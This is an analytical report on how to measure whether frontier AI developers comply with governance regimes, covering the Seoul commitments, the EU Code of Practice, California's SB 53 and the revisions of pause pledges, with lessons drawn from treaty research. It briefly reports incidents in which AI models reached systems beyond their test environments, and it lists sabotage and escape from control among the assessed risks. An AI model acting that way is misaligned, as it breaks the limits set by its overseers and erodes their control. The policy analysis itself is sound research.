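# Indicators that AI developers are complying with a governance regime

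## What counts as compliance, and what an indicator must show

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have adopted rules and pledges on how companies should develop the most capable AI models. Some are laws backed by fines, while others are promises that companies made at a summit or at the White House. Here, a governance regime is a set of such rules and pledges, legally binding or not, together with the bodies that oversee them. These regimes apply mostly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

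Compliance is conduct that matches what a rule or pledge requires. Outsiders can seldom observe it in AI developers, because testing, security work and release decisions happen inside the company. Anyone who wants to know whether a rule makes a difference therefore has to rely on indicators, which are observable signs that stand in for compliance. Examples include a signature, a published policy, a score, a regulator's file and an engineer's resignation letter. Scholars of treaties and organisations faced the same problem decades before AI policy existed, and most of the concepts below come from them.

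### The regimes

| Regime | Date | Binding force | Who is covered | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | Voluntary | Companies that signed | No designated body |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | Voluntary | Companies that signed | No designated body |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force August 2024; duties from August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 | Binding | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable | The European Commission's AI Office |
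| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | July 2025 | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance with the Act | Providers that signed | The AI Office |
| California SB 53 | September 2025; in force January 2026 | Binding | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | State Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports |
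| New York RAISE Act | December 2025; in force 1 January 2027 | Binding from that date | Large frontier developers | State Attorney General and an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–2026 legislative session | Binding once enacted and in effect | Frontier developers | State authorities |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Companies that signed | Auditors from outside the company |

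The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). Evidence from 2026 therefore shows what developers did before they had any duty under the act, though some may have prepared early.

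Research on treaties gives little support for reading the column on binding force as a ranking of how well developers will comply. *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (Young 2011) reviewed three decades of work and found no evidence that making an agreement legally binding increases compliance. It also noted that negotiators who insist on binding agreements often get weaker provisions. The finding on compliance may not apply to companies, since an attorney general can take a company to court far more easily than anyone can punish a country.

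### Output, outcome and impact

Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework, a document that explains how it identifies severe risks and what it will do about them. The developer promises to test every new model before release to see whether it could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that could until safeguards are in place.

The published promise is an output, meaning that a rule or policy exists. An outcome is a change in conduct, such as staff running tests before release that they would otherwise have run late or skipped, and managers holding back a model that fails. Impact is the fall in risk, meaning that fewer people get close to a weapon with the model's help than otherwise would have. *Multiple Measurement of International Regime Effectiveness*, a comparison of the ozone and climate regimes, uses the same three terms. Young keeps the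 first two and calls the third problem solving.

Each step is harder to observe than the one before. Anyone can quickly find the output on the company's website. Checking the outcome requires access to test records and release dates, or to people who were there. Impact may never be visible, because success means that an attack does not happen.

Fewer regimes also succeed at each later step. Young cites a dataset of 37 cases in environmental governance, in which half the regimes changed behaviour and 35% played a significant part in solving the problem. Those figures rest on researchers' judgements about cause, and some of the cases are components of a single larger regime, so the percentages should not be applied to AI. Still, one would expect fewer regimes to help solve a problem than to change behaviour, which is a reason not to assess a regime only by counting policies.

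What counts as compliance depends on which step a rule governs. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to follow it. Posting the framework on a website fulfills the first duty, and a reader can verify that directly. The posted framework is only an indicator, and perhaps a poor one, that the developer is following it.

Researchers on treaties have tried to put the gap between what happened and what would have happened anyway into a single number. Young gives the formula

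E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

where AP is actual performance, NR is performance had there been no regime, and CO is the collective optimum, the best result the parties could have reached together. A value of 0 means that the regime made no difference and a value of 1 that it achieved everything possible. Take invented figures for the testing promise. Developers properly test 55 of 100 new models before release, the ideal is all 100, and without the rule they would have tested 40. Then E = (55 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.25. If they would have tested 55 without any rule, E is zero, and the compliance rate is 55% in both cases. Young finds the measure attractive in concept and hard to apply. The trouble is mostly NR, which nobody ever observes.

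### High compliance with an easy rule

Effectiveness is the reduction in harm or risk that a regime causes, and it can be absent even when compliance is nearly perfect. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives the example of whaling treaties, which for most of their history set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Whalers stayed within the quotas, but the quotas changed almost nothing. Raustiala defines effectiveness more modestly than this report does, as desired changes in behaviour, because the underlying problem usually has too many causes to disentangle. The whaling quotas failed by that definition too. Evidence that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data later cast doubt on the compliance record. An indicator built on whalers' own reports would have given a false measure of compliance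 and no information about effectiveness.

Compliance can also be accidental. Factories in the former Soviet states met many environmental treaties in the 1990s because economic collapse had cut their production. Similarly, an AI developer that releases no new models for a year because it lacks money or chips keeps all its promises about testing before release.

A rule can also change behavior when compliance is low. Most drivers exceed speed limits but still drive more slowly than they would without them. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first months, although most of the fast drivers came from other states. Los Angeles exceeded federal ozone limits on as many as 180 days a year in the late 1980s and, on an official estimate, on fewer than 60 days in 1999.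 The air was much cleaner, although the city was still out of compliance. Raustiala concludes that a compliance rate alone does not show what effect a rule had; to judge that, one has to ask what people would have done without the rule.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that states choose which treaties to make, and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. They were replying to scholars they called the managerial school, who had observed that states generally keep their treaties with very little enforcement, and had inferred that enforcement hardly matters. In the managerial view, breaches come from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and the remedy is advice, money and transparency.

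In their illustration, a school board member wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She counts wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, and at fifteen in a neighbouring district that made no cuts. The counts are equally low, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier pieces.

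The difficulty of the music corresponds to the depth of cooperation, which Downs and colleagues define as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They relate depth to enforcement using a model of two countries that each charge a 100 percent tariff when they do not cooperate. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so the threatened punishment, a return to high tariffs for some number of periods, has to last longer. Under their assumptions, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. A regime without enforcement can therefore have excellent compliance if it requires very little.

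The historical evidence for Downs and colleagues' argument is mixed. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms fits, because it froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s also fits, because it was highly ambitious and badly violated. Japan's battleship *Yamato*, for example, was 95 percent heavier than announced. The late Cold War treaties on missiles and conventional forces in Europe fit less well, because they required deep cuts but had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues discount these treaties because the Soviet system that would have been the baseline ceased to exist. That is a fair point about the baseline, but it also removes the cases that most challenge their argument. On the treaty that protects the ozone layer, they side with economists who think polluters were ready to cut back anyway, whereas Young cites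 detailed case studies and counts it among the regimes that observers widely regard as effective. These disputes do not undermine Downs and colleagues' argument about inference, which depends only on the possibility that parties choose easy rules.

For AI, the question is what a developer would have done without a pledge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework before the Seoul commitments of May 2024, so promising to publish one required little change from them, while a company without a framework had to do new work to keep the same promise. We can learn little about either kind of company from a compliance rate that pools them. Where a rule requires a difficult change, we should expect some recorded breaches, so a record with none is a reason to look again at how much the rule requires.

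### Agreements that constrain and agreements that screen

Parties choose which agreements to join as well as what goes into them. Members and non-members can therefore differ because those who already behaved well chose to join, which is called a selection effect. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) gave the problem its usual formulation, in which an agreement constrains if members behave better because they joined and screens if joining only sorts the willing from the unwilling.

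She studies Article VIII of the treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), under which a state commits not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as bills for imports. Her data cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), and non-signatories in 76% (1,326 of 1,746). Judged by this difference alone, the treaty would appear to have a very large effect.

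The timing suggests otherwise, because among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years *before* signature. In those years they behaved in a way that was statistically indistinguishable from states that had already signed. Their conduct was best in the year they signed and slipped a little afterwards. IMF practice explains much of this, since its officials first pressed a government to remove restrictions and usually urged it to sign only when it had done so. Von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. After adjusting statistically for unmeasured reasons to sign, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, she found that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain governments.

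Von Stein considers whether the treaty itself caused the fall before signature, because governments about to sign cleaned up early to gain a good reputation with investors. She rejects this, partly because governments that cared so much about reputation would be unlikely to slip after signing, and partly because future signatories already behaved better than permanent non-signatories long before they signed. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that selection bias is a real problem but argue that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, so proof of screening does not disprove constraint. They also object to the strong assumptions behind her estimator. Their logical point seems right, but von Stein is still right that, whichever estimator one prefers, the raw gap between 26% and 76% does not measure the treaty's effect.

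If an agreement admits only those who already behave well, membership is strong evidence of compliance but no evidence of effectiveness. How strong the evidence of compliance is depends on how carefully members are screened. IMF officials looked at a country's restrictions before encouraging it to sign Article VIII. The AI pledges of 2023 and 2024 set no comparable test of conduct, so signing them reveals less about a company than signing Article VIII revealed about a country. The early fall in restrictions also matters for studies of AI laws, because a researcher who compares conduct just before and just after a law takes effect will miss any change that developers made in anticipation of it.

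### Two forms of decoupling

Even a rule that demands substantial change from unwilling members can leave practice unchanged if the people under it adopt the policy and carry on as before. Sociologists call this decoupling. Meyer and Rowan introduced the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), arguing that many formal structures exist because the surrounding society expects them. An organisation that adopts the expected structure gains legitimacy and resources and is more likely to survive, whether or not the structure helps with the work. Its members then keep the structure separate from their daily activities, and "a logic of confidence and good faith" replaces inspection and evaluation.

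In the running example, the developer has published its framework, named a safety committee and put the weapons test on the release checklist. But when a launch date approaches, managers give the testers two days instead of the planned month, or release the model and test it afterwards. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because the developer adopted the framework and set the launch date in response to different pressures.

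Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this gap policy–practice decoupling. They argued that scholars' attention to it had hidden a second form, means–ends decoupling, which was more common and had larger consequences. In means–ends decoupling, people do what the policy requires, but their actions have no clear connection to its purpose. For example, the testers get their full month and follow the procedure exactly, but the test measures whether a model can recite textbook biology, while the real danger lies in its help with failed laboratory steps. Unlike an easy rule, which leaves conduct as it was, such a requirement changes conduct a good deal, at some expense, but full compliance with it doesn't reduce the risk.

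Bromley and Powell expect such gaps to make an organisation increasingly complex, keep it constantly reforming, and divert resources from its core goals, as people monitor and evaluate activities whose results they cannot see. They base their claim that this form is more common on a review and critique of existing research, and did not count cases. The claim is still somewhat plausible for AI safety, since developers and regulators often do not know which tests or safeguards reduce severe risks.

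The two forms call for different evidence. An inspector with access to test records can find out that a company skipped a promised test. But an inspector who only checks those records against the promise will pass a company that ran a useless test as promised. To detect that, someone has to examine whether the test works.

### Kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which an indicator measures what people take it to measure. Validating a compliance indicator means finding out whether it tracks compliance, and researchers have several ways to do this.

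Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. If a scorecard ranks developers in about the same order as an independent examination of their test records, both become more credible. The measures have to use different evidence, because two scorecards compiled from the same published policies will agree even if developers follow none of those policies.

An indicator has predictive validity if it correlates with later conduct, for example if developers with detailed frameworks this year are more likely to run the promised tests next year. The indicator need not cause the conduct, and for von Stein's signatories, signing mostly did not. With so few frontier developers and only a few years of records, some indicator will match later conduct by chance. A prediction is therefore stronger evidence if the researcher wrote it down beforehand.

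An indicator must also tell compliers from non-compliers. Researchers test this by taking cases in which they already know the conduct and looking at whether the indicator separates them, a check that goes by the name of known-groups validity. (Discriminant validity, which sounds similar, means that an indicator does *not* track things it should be independent of, such as the size of a company's communications department.)

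A sign that nearly every complier displays may still be almost worthless as evidence of compliance if most non-compliers display it too. Suppose that 95% of compliers and 80% of non-compliers publish a safety framework. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a framework should raise the probability of compliance to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. The absence of a framework would be more informative, and should lower the probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. A more demanding sign is letting outside evaluators publish adverse findings, meaning results that point to a safety problem in an identifiable model or developer, without the company's approval. If 60% of compliers but only 10% of non-compliers allow this, seeing that permission should raise the probability from even odds to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10), or about 86%, even though four in ten compliers don't give it. All these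 percentages are invented. Real ones would have to come from cases in which someone has independently established whether the developer complied, and such cases are scarce.

These rates would not stay fixed either. When reputation or fines come to depend on a sign, non-compliers have a reason to game it, producing the sign without changing their conduct. In the first example, as the share of non-compliers showing the sign rises from 80% towards 95%, the probability that a developer showing it is compliant falls from 54% back towards 50%.

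## Signatures, published policies and withdrawals

The easiest way to track an AI governance regime is to count who has signed its pledges and who has published the policies those pledges call for. The lists are public, so anyone can repeat the count. But the count only measures outputs, and some of the most important changes since 2024 did not change it.

### Seoul signatories and their frameworks

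Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, according to a UK government announcement that day. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. Four more companies joined three days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, named them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

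METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In the version from about March 2025, 11 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, although xAI's was only a draft. Several of these came out in the days before the summit. Seven signatories had published nothing similar: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

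By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also counts twelve. The newcomer was Nvidia, which had joined the Seoul commitments late. Ten of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul had a framework in early 2025, and by METR's criterion none of the other six had caught up by December, ten months after the deadline. At least two were still behind in June 2026. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, found no published framework at Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

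The total also depends on what counts as a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen had not fulfilled every component of the promise by the deadline. It counted Meta and xAI among them, although both are on METR's list of companies that published frameworks. The two counts are compatible because METR indexes documents without endorsing their substance. But the choice of count determines whether most of the original signatories appear to have kept the promise or broken it.

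### Who signed the EU Code and the White House accord

The EU Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The September 2026 version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed all three, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign any. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI called other parts of the AI Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

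An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 full signatories to the Code. Eight small firms, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, have since disappeared from it without a stated reason, and AI Studio Delta has been added. The total fell by a quarter even though no leading developer left, so on its own it is a misleading measure of support for the Code. It is also a poor measure of coverage, because the safety chapter matters only for the few providers of the most advanced models, and other companies may sign it voluntarily.

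Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories to the Code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta's refusal to sign breaks no rule, but a company outside the Code has to demonstrate compliance with the Act by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Meta gave up the benefits of signing, which suggests that it expected the burden of the Code's terms to outweigh them. A pledge that some leading companies turn down probably requires more than one that all of them accept.

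The White House Accord on Super Intelligence had no such trouble with Meta or xAI. On 29 September 2026 six executives signed it with President Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump posted the two-page text on his social network, Truth Social, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

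1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and that prevent them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

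The third layer could be demanding, but, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, the accord does not create a common auditor or set a testing method. In the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), none of the four layers has a deadline or requires anyone to publish a result. The accord's demands on a company therefore depend largely on which auditor the company accepts and what it lets the auditor see.

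Politics may also explain some signatures. The US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the EU Code, while the president presented the accord. A company that signs one and declines the other may be responding as much to which government is asking as to the terms.

| Developer | Seoul pledge | Published framework | EU Code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
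| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Signed | Yes | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Yes | Declined | Signed |
| xAI | Signed | Yes | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Nvidia | Signed in 2025 | Yes | Not listed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Yes | Signed | Not a signatory |
| Mistral | Signed | No | Signed | Not a signatory |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Signed | No | Not listed | Not a signatory |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Not listed | No | Not listed | Not a signatory |

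### Pause pledges before and after revision

A list of signatories changes only when someone joins or leaves. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records one update, which added names in February 2025. Meanwhile, companies on the list have rewritten their promises.

Pause pledges, which are promises to stop training or releasing models when the necessary safeguards are not ready, have changed the most. METR (2025) listed conditions for halting deployment among the elements shared by the frameworks of early 2025. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally.

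| Company | Earlier pledge | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 (September 2023): pause training of more powerful models if safety procedures cannot keep up | Version 3.0 (February 2026): no general promise to pause alone; any delay depends on a significant lead over competitors |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, beta (December 2023): release only models whose risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower, and develop further only those at "high" or lower | Version 2 (April 2025): OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
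| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 (May 2024): put deployment or development on hold, or take other protective steps, if a model nears a danger threshold before safeguards are ready | Version 2.0 (February 2025): adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (February 2025): stop developing a model that reaches "critical" risk if Meta cannot mitigate it | Weakened or voided by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute |

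These revisions differ in severity. OpenAI kept its thresholds and promised to publicly acknowledge any adjustment it made because of a rival. Anthropic gave up the central promise of its policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes that promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not in place before a model reached the next capability level. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

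The revisions at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all add a condition about other companies. Someone with access to a developer's test results and safeguards could in principle determine whether the old pledges required it to stop. To apply the new pledges, that person also needs to know how far ahead the developer is, or how well its rivals protect their models. The developer usually makes that judgement itself, so a breach is harder to prove.

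Anthropic's reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to a company statement reported by Firstpost. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones lose influence over how the technology develops. This argument has some force, because if one company's pause only sends its customers to a less cautious rival, the total risk may not fall. Keeping the pledge could therefore have meant high compliance without reducing risk.

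In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, an Anthropic insider adds that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The insider also concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably. A critic replying to the post on the forum LessWrong objected that the old policy was clearly presented as unconditional, so making it conditional was a "massive" change. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher, and wrote of a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share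 its concerns. Those concerns may influence how serious they consider the change, but Anthropic does not dispute that it dropped the commitment.

Both sides can be right about the wording, but the timing matters more to someone using the pledge as an indicator. A promise to pause is easy to keep while a developer's models are far from the danger level, and becomes harder to keep as they approach it. If the developer can withdraw the promise at that point, the earlier promise is weak evidence of what the developer will do then. The withdrawal is better evidence, because a company that expected never to need the freedom to continue would have had little reason to withdraw the promise.

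It is less clear whether the revisions breach the Seoul pledge. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and a company that intends to continue because its rivals do is at odds with that promise. But the text copied in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allows a company's approach to evolve if it publishes the change and its reasons, as Anthropic did. A signatory can therefore give up much of what it promised and remain in good standing.

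Measuring compliance against a company's current policy can also mislead, because compliance can rise when the rules become easier, as the music did in Downs and colleagues' example of school concerts. A developer that would have broken version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy by continuing to train might fully comply with version 3.0. Anthropic has published nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, but has remained a single entry in METR's count of companies with a framework throughout.

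In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. The Future of Life Institute points out that these statements apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The statements also don't specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide, and no company committed to stopping first.

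### The norm-cascade model

Counts of adopters over time are more interesting if they show why companies adopt. The standard account in international relations comes from *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), which defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity and divides a norm's life into three stages.

In the first stage, emergence, people whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, such as campaigners for women's suffrage, try to persuade a critical mass of states. Adoption is slow and usually needs strong domestic support. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, though some states matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. In the second stage, the cascade, other states adopt the norm quickly, often without much domestic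 demand, because their leaders want legitimacy, conformity and esteem. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted, and law, professional training and bureaucratic routine maintain it. The ban on anti-personnel landmines fits this model well. About 60 states supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

The model predicts that adoption will follow an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, rising steeply after the tipping point and levelling off once nearly everyone has adopted. At first sight the AI record looks similar. Of the 20 companies that eventually signed the Seoul pledge, 3 (15%) had a safety framework when the summit opened, 11 (55%) had one by about March 2025 and 12 (60%) had one by December 2025.

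A deadline is a simpler explanation for the steep part of this curve. Sixteen companies promised on the same day to publish by the same date, and several did so in the final week. They could have done this whether or not they cared about conforming. The period after the deadline is a better test. By then, well over a third of the companies had adopted, including all the leading American developers, so the model predicts that the remaining signatories would follow quickly. Only Nvidia did so in the rest of 2025. The curve levelled off at 60% instead of near 100%, and major companies such as Mistral and Zhipu had not published.

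The wording of the norm spread further. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that a set of AI safety commitments by Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, used language similar to the Seoul pledge on testing for severe threats, transparency and organisational structures, as one would expect from firms seeking legitimacy. But MiniMax and 01.AI, the two Chinese companies that joined the Seoul pledge in February 2025, had not published a framework by December, and in 2026 the Future of Life Institute found none at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, which had also made commitments.

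The frameworks combined two norms. The first is that a frontier developer should publish how it manages severe risks. It spread, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on it, which resembles internalisation through law. The second is that a developer should stop on its own when its safeguards are not ready. Four leading companies adopted this norm in some form and then retreated from it between February 2025 and mid-2026, at a stage when, according to the model, they should have been taking it for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink do not claim that every norm completes the cycle, so the retreat does not refute them. But it makes a rising count of frameworks poor evidence that developers have internalised the second norm. And with only twenty companies, the shape of the curve cannot show whether they acted because they wanted to conform, faced a deadline or expected a law.

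### When a voluntary policy becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53 turned part of the first norm into law on 1 January 2026. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet the new duty. The framework sets out how the company assesses and mitigates risks from cyber offence, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and from AI systems that sabotage work or escape control. It also describes a tiered system for evaluating capabilities and explains how the company protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic said much of the content evolved from what it had done for years.

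Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document containing what it regards as best practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. In the same announcement, it argued that because the law formalised practices that responsible developers already followed, companies could not abandon them "quietly later once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies".

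Less than two months later, Anthropic removed the promise to pause unilaterally from its voluntary policy. It publicly announced and explained the change, giving competition as a reason. The two events are consistent. SB 53 requires the transparency practices but doesn't require a developer to promise a pause, so Anthropic remained free to remove the pledge.

A duty to follow its published framework also gives a company a reason to be careful about what it promises there. An ambitious promise in a compliance document can become a violation, whereas a company can revise the same promise in a voluntary policy and face only some bad press. This incentive could explain why Anthropic keeps two documents, but so could its stated reason, that best practice may run ahead of regulation. A researcher who wants to know a developer's legal obligations should read the compliance framework and not count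 promises that appear only in the voluntary policy.

The law also changes what a published framework reveals. In 2023, when no law required a framework, publishing one set Anthropic apart from most other developers. From 2026, SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, so publication shows only that they have met the most visible part of their legal duty. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European compliance deadlines approached. This suggests that the laws had some effect on the documents, perhaps before anyone could enforce them, so the improvement is not evidence that the companies would have made it voluntarily.

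### What a count can establish

Counts of signatures and published policies reliably show which developers a regime covers. DeepSeek and Alibaba are outside all three agreements in the table above, so those agreements would not cover their models even if every member complied perfectly. Counts can also show whether commitments are growing or shrinking, provided that the researcher tracks named companies instead of totals and reads each new version of their policies. They also identify the companies that have not joined or published, which may be more informative than the members. Meta's absence from the EU Code is a reason to examine what the Code requires. Mistral signed in Seoul but has no published framework, which is a reason to ask how much its signature meant.

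Signatures cannot show how a company behaves. Infosecurity Magazine noted that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems beyond the test environment before they signed the White House accord, which includes a promise to prevent models from accessing systems in unintended ways. The signatures show that the three companies publicly accept this aim. Auditors, and anyone else who can compare a company's promises with records of what it did, must judge whether the controls now work.

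## Scorecards built from public documents

In a count of published policies, a detailed policy that a company follows counts the same as a thin one that it ignores. Scorecards are meant to recover the lost detail. Their compilers break a pledge or standard into many small questions, look for the answers in public documents, and add up the results. Journalists and legislators can then easily compare companies by score. The meaning of a score depends on choices the compilers make before scoring, especially how to treat a company that has published nothing on a question.

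### From a pledge to thirty questions

The White House commitments of 2023 take up three pages and set no conditions for what counts as keeping them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned them into a score for each of the 16 companies that signed. Seven companies had signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. There are eight commitments:

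1. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.
2. Sharing information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protecting model weights from theft.
4. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws.
5. Marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them.
6. Reporting publicly on what models can do and how safe they are.
7. Research on risks to society.
8. Using AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

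Wang and colleagues first split the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original text. They split the seventh commitment into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

Next, the researchers had to decide what would count as a yes. For the question on trust and safety teams, they required a company to name such a team and its documents to indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. The White House never set that test. Only Google and Inflection passed it, and more companies would have passed a looser one.

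They then gathered evidence published up to 31 December 2024, by hand and with an automated search. They used only what the companies had disclosed, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two authors independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. Where they disagreed, the whole team discussed the case and settled on a final score. A company's result is the share of the 30 points it earned.

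A zero means that the team did not find enough public evidence. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received no point for them because nothing showed that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security, though they may have covered all three. The companies promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, so a company could keep its promises and still score badly.

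The opposite error is also possible. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also acted against the commitment's aim. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organisations, even though its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it.

A point also does not show that the pledge changed what a company did. The automated search covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so a company could get full credit for a practice it already had. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether they did anything they would not have done without it.

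### The scores and the points awarded by default

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13.3%). The mean score was 53.3%. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. Forum members averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

The forum may have caused some of this gap, since it publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. It is at least as plausible that companies already more likely to comply chose to join. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months before evidence collection ended, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the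 commitments better. Von Stein found the same pattern among states that signed Article VIII.

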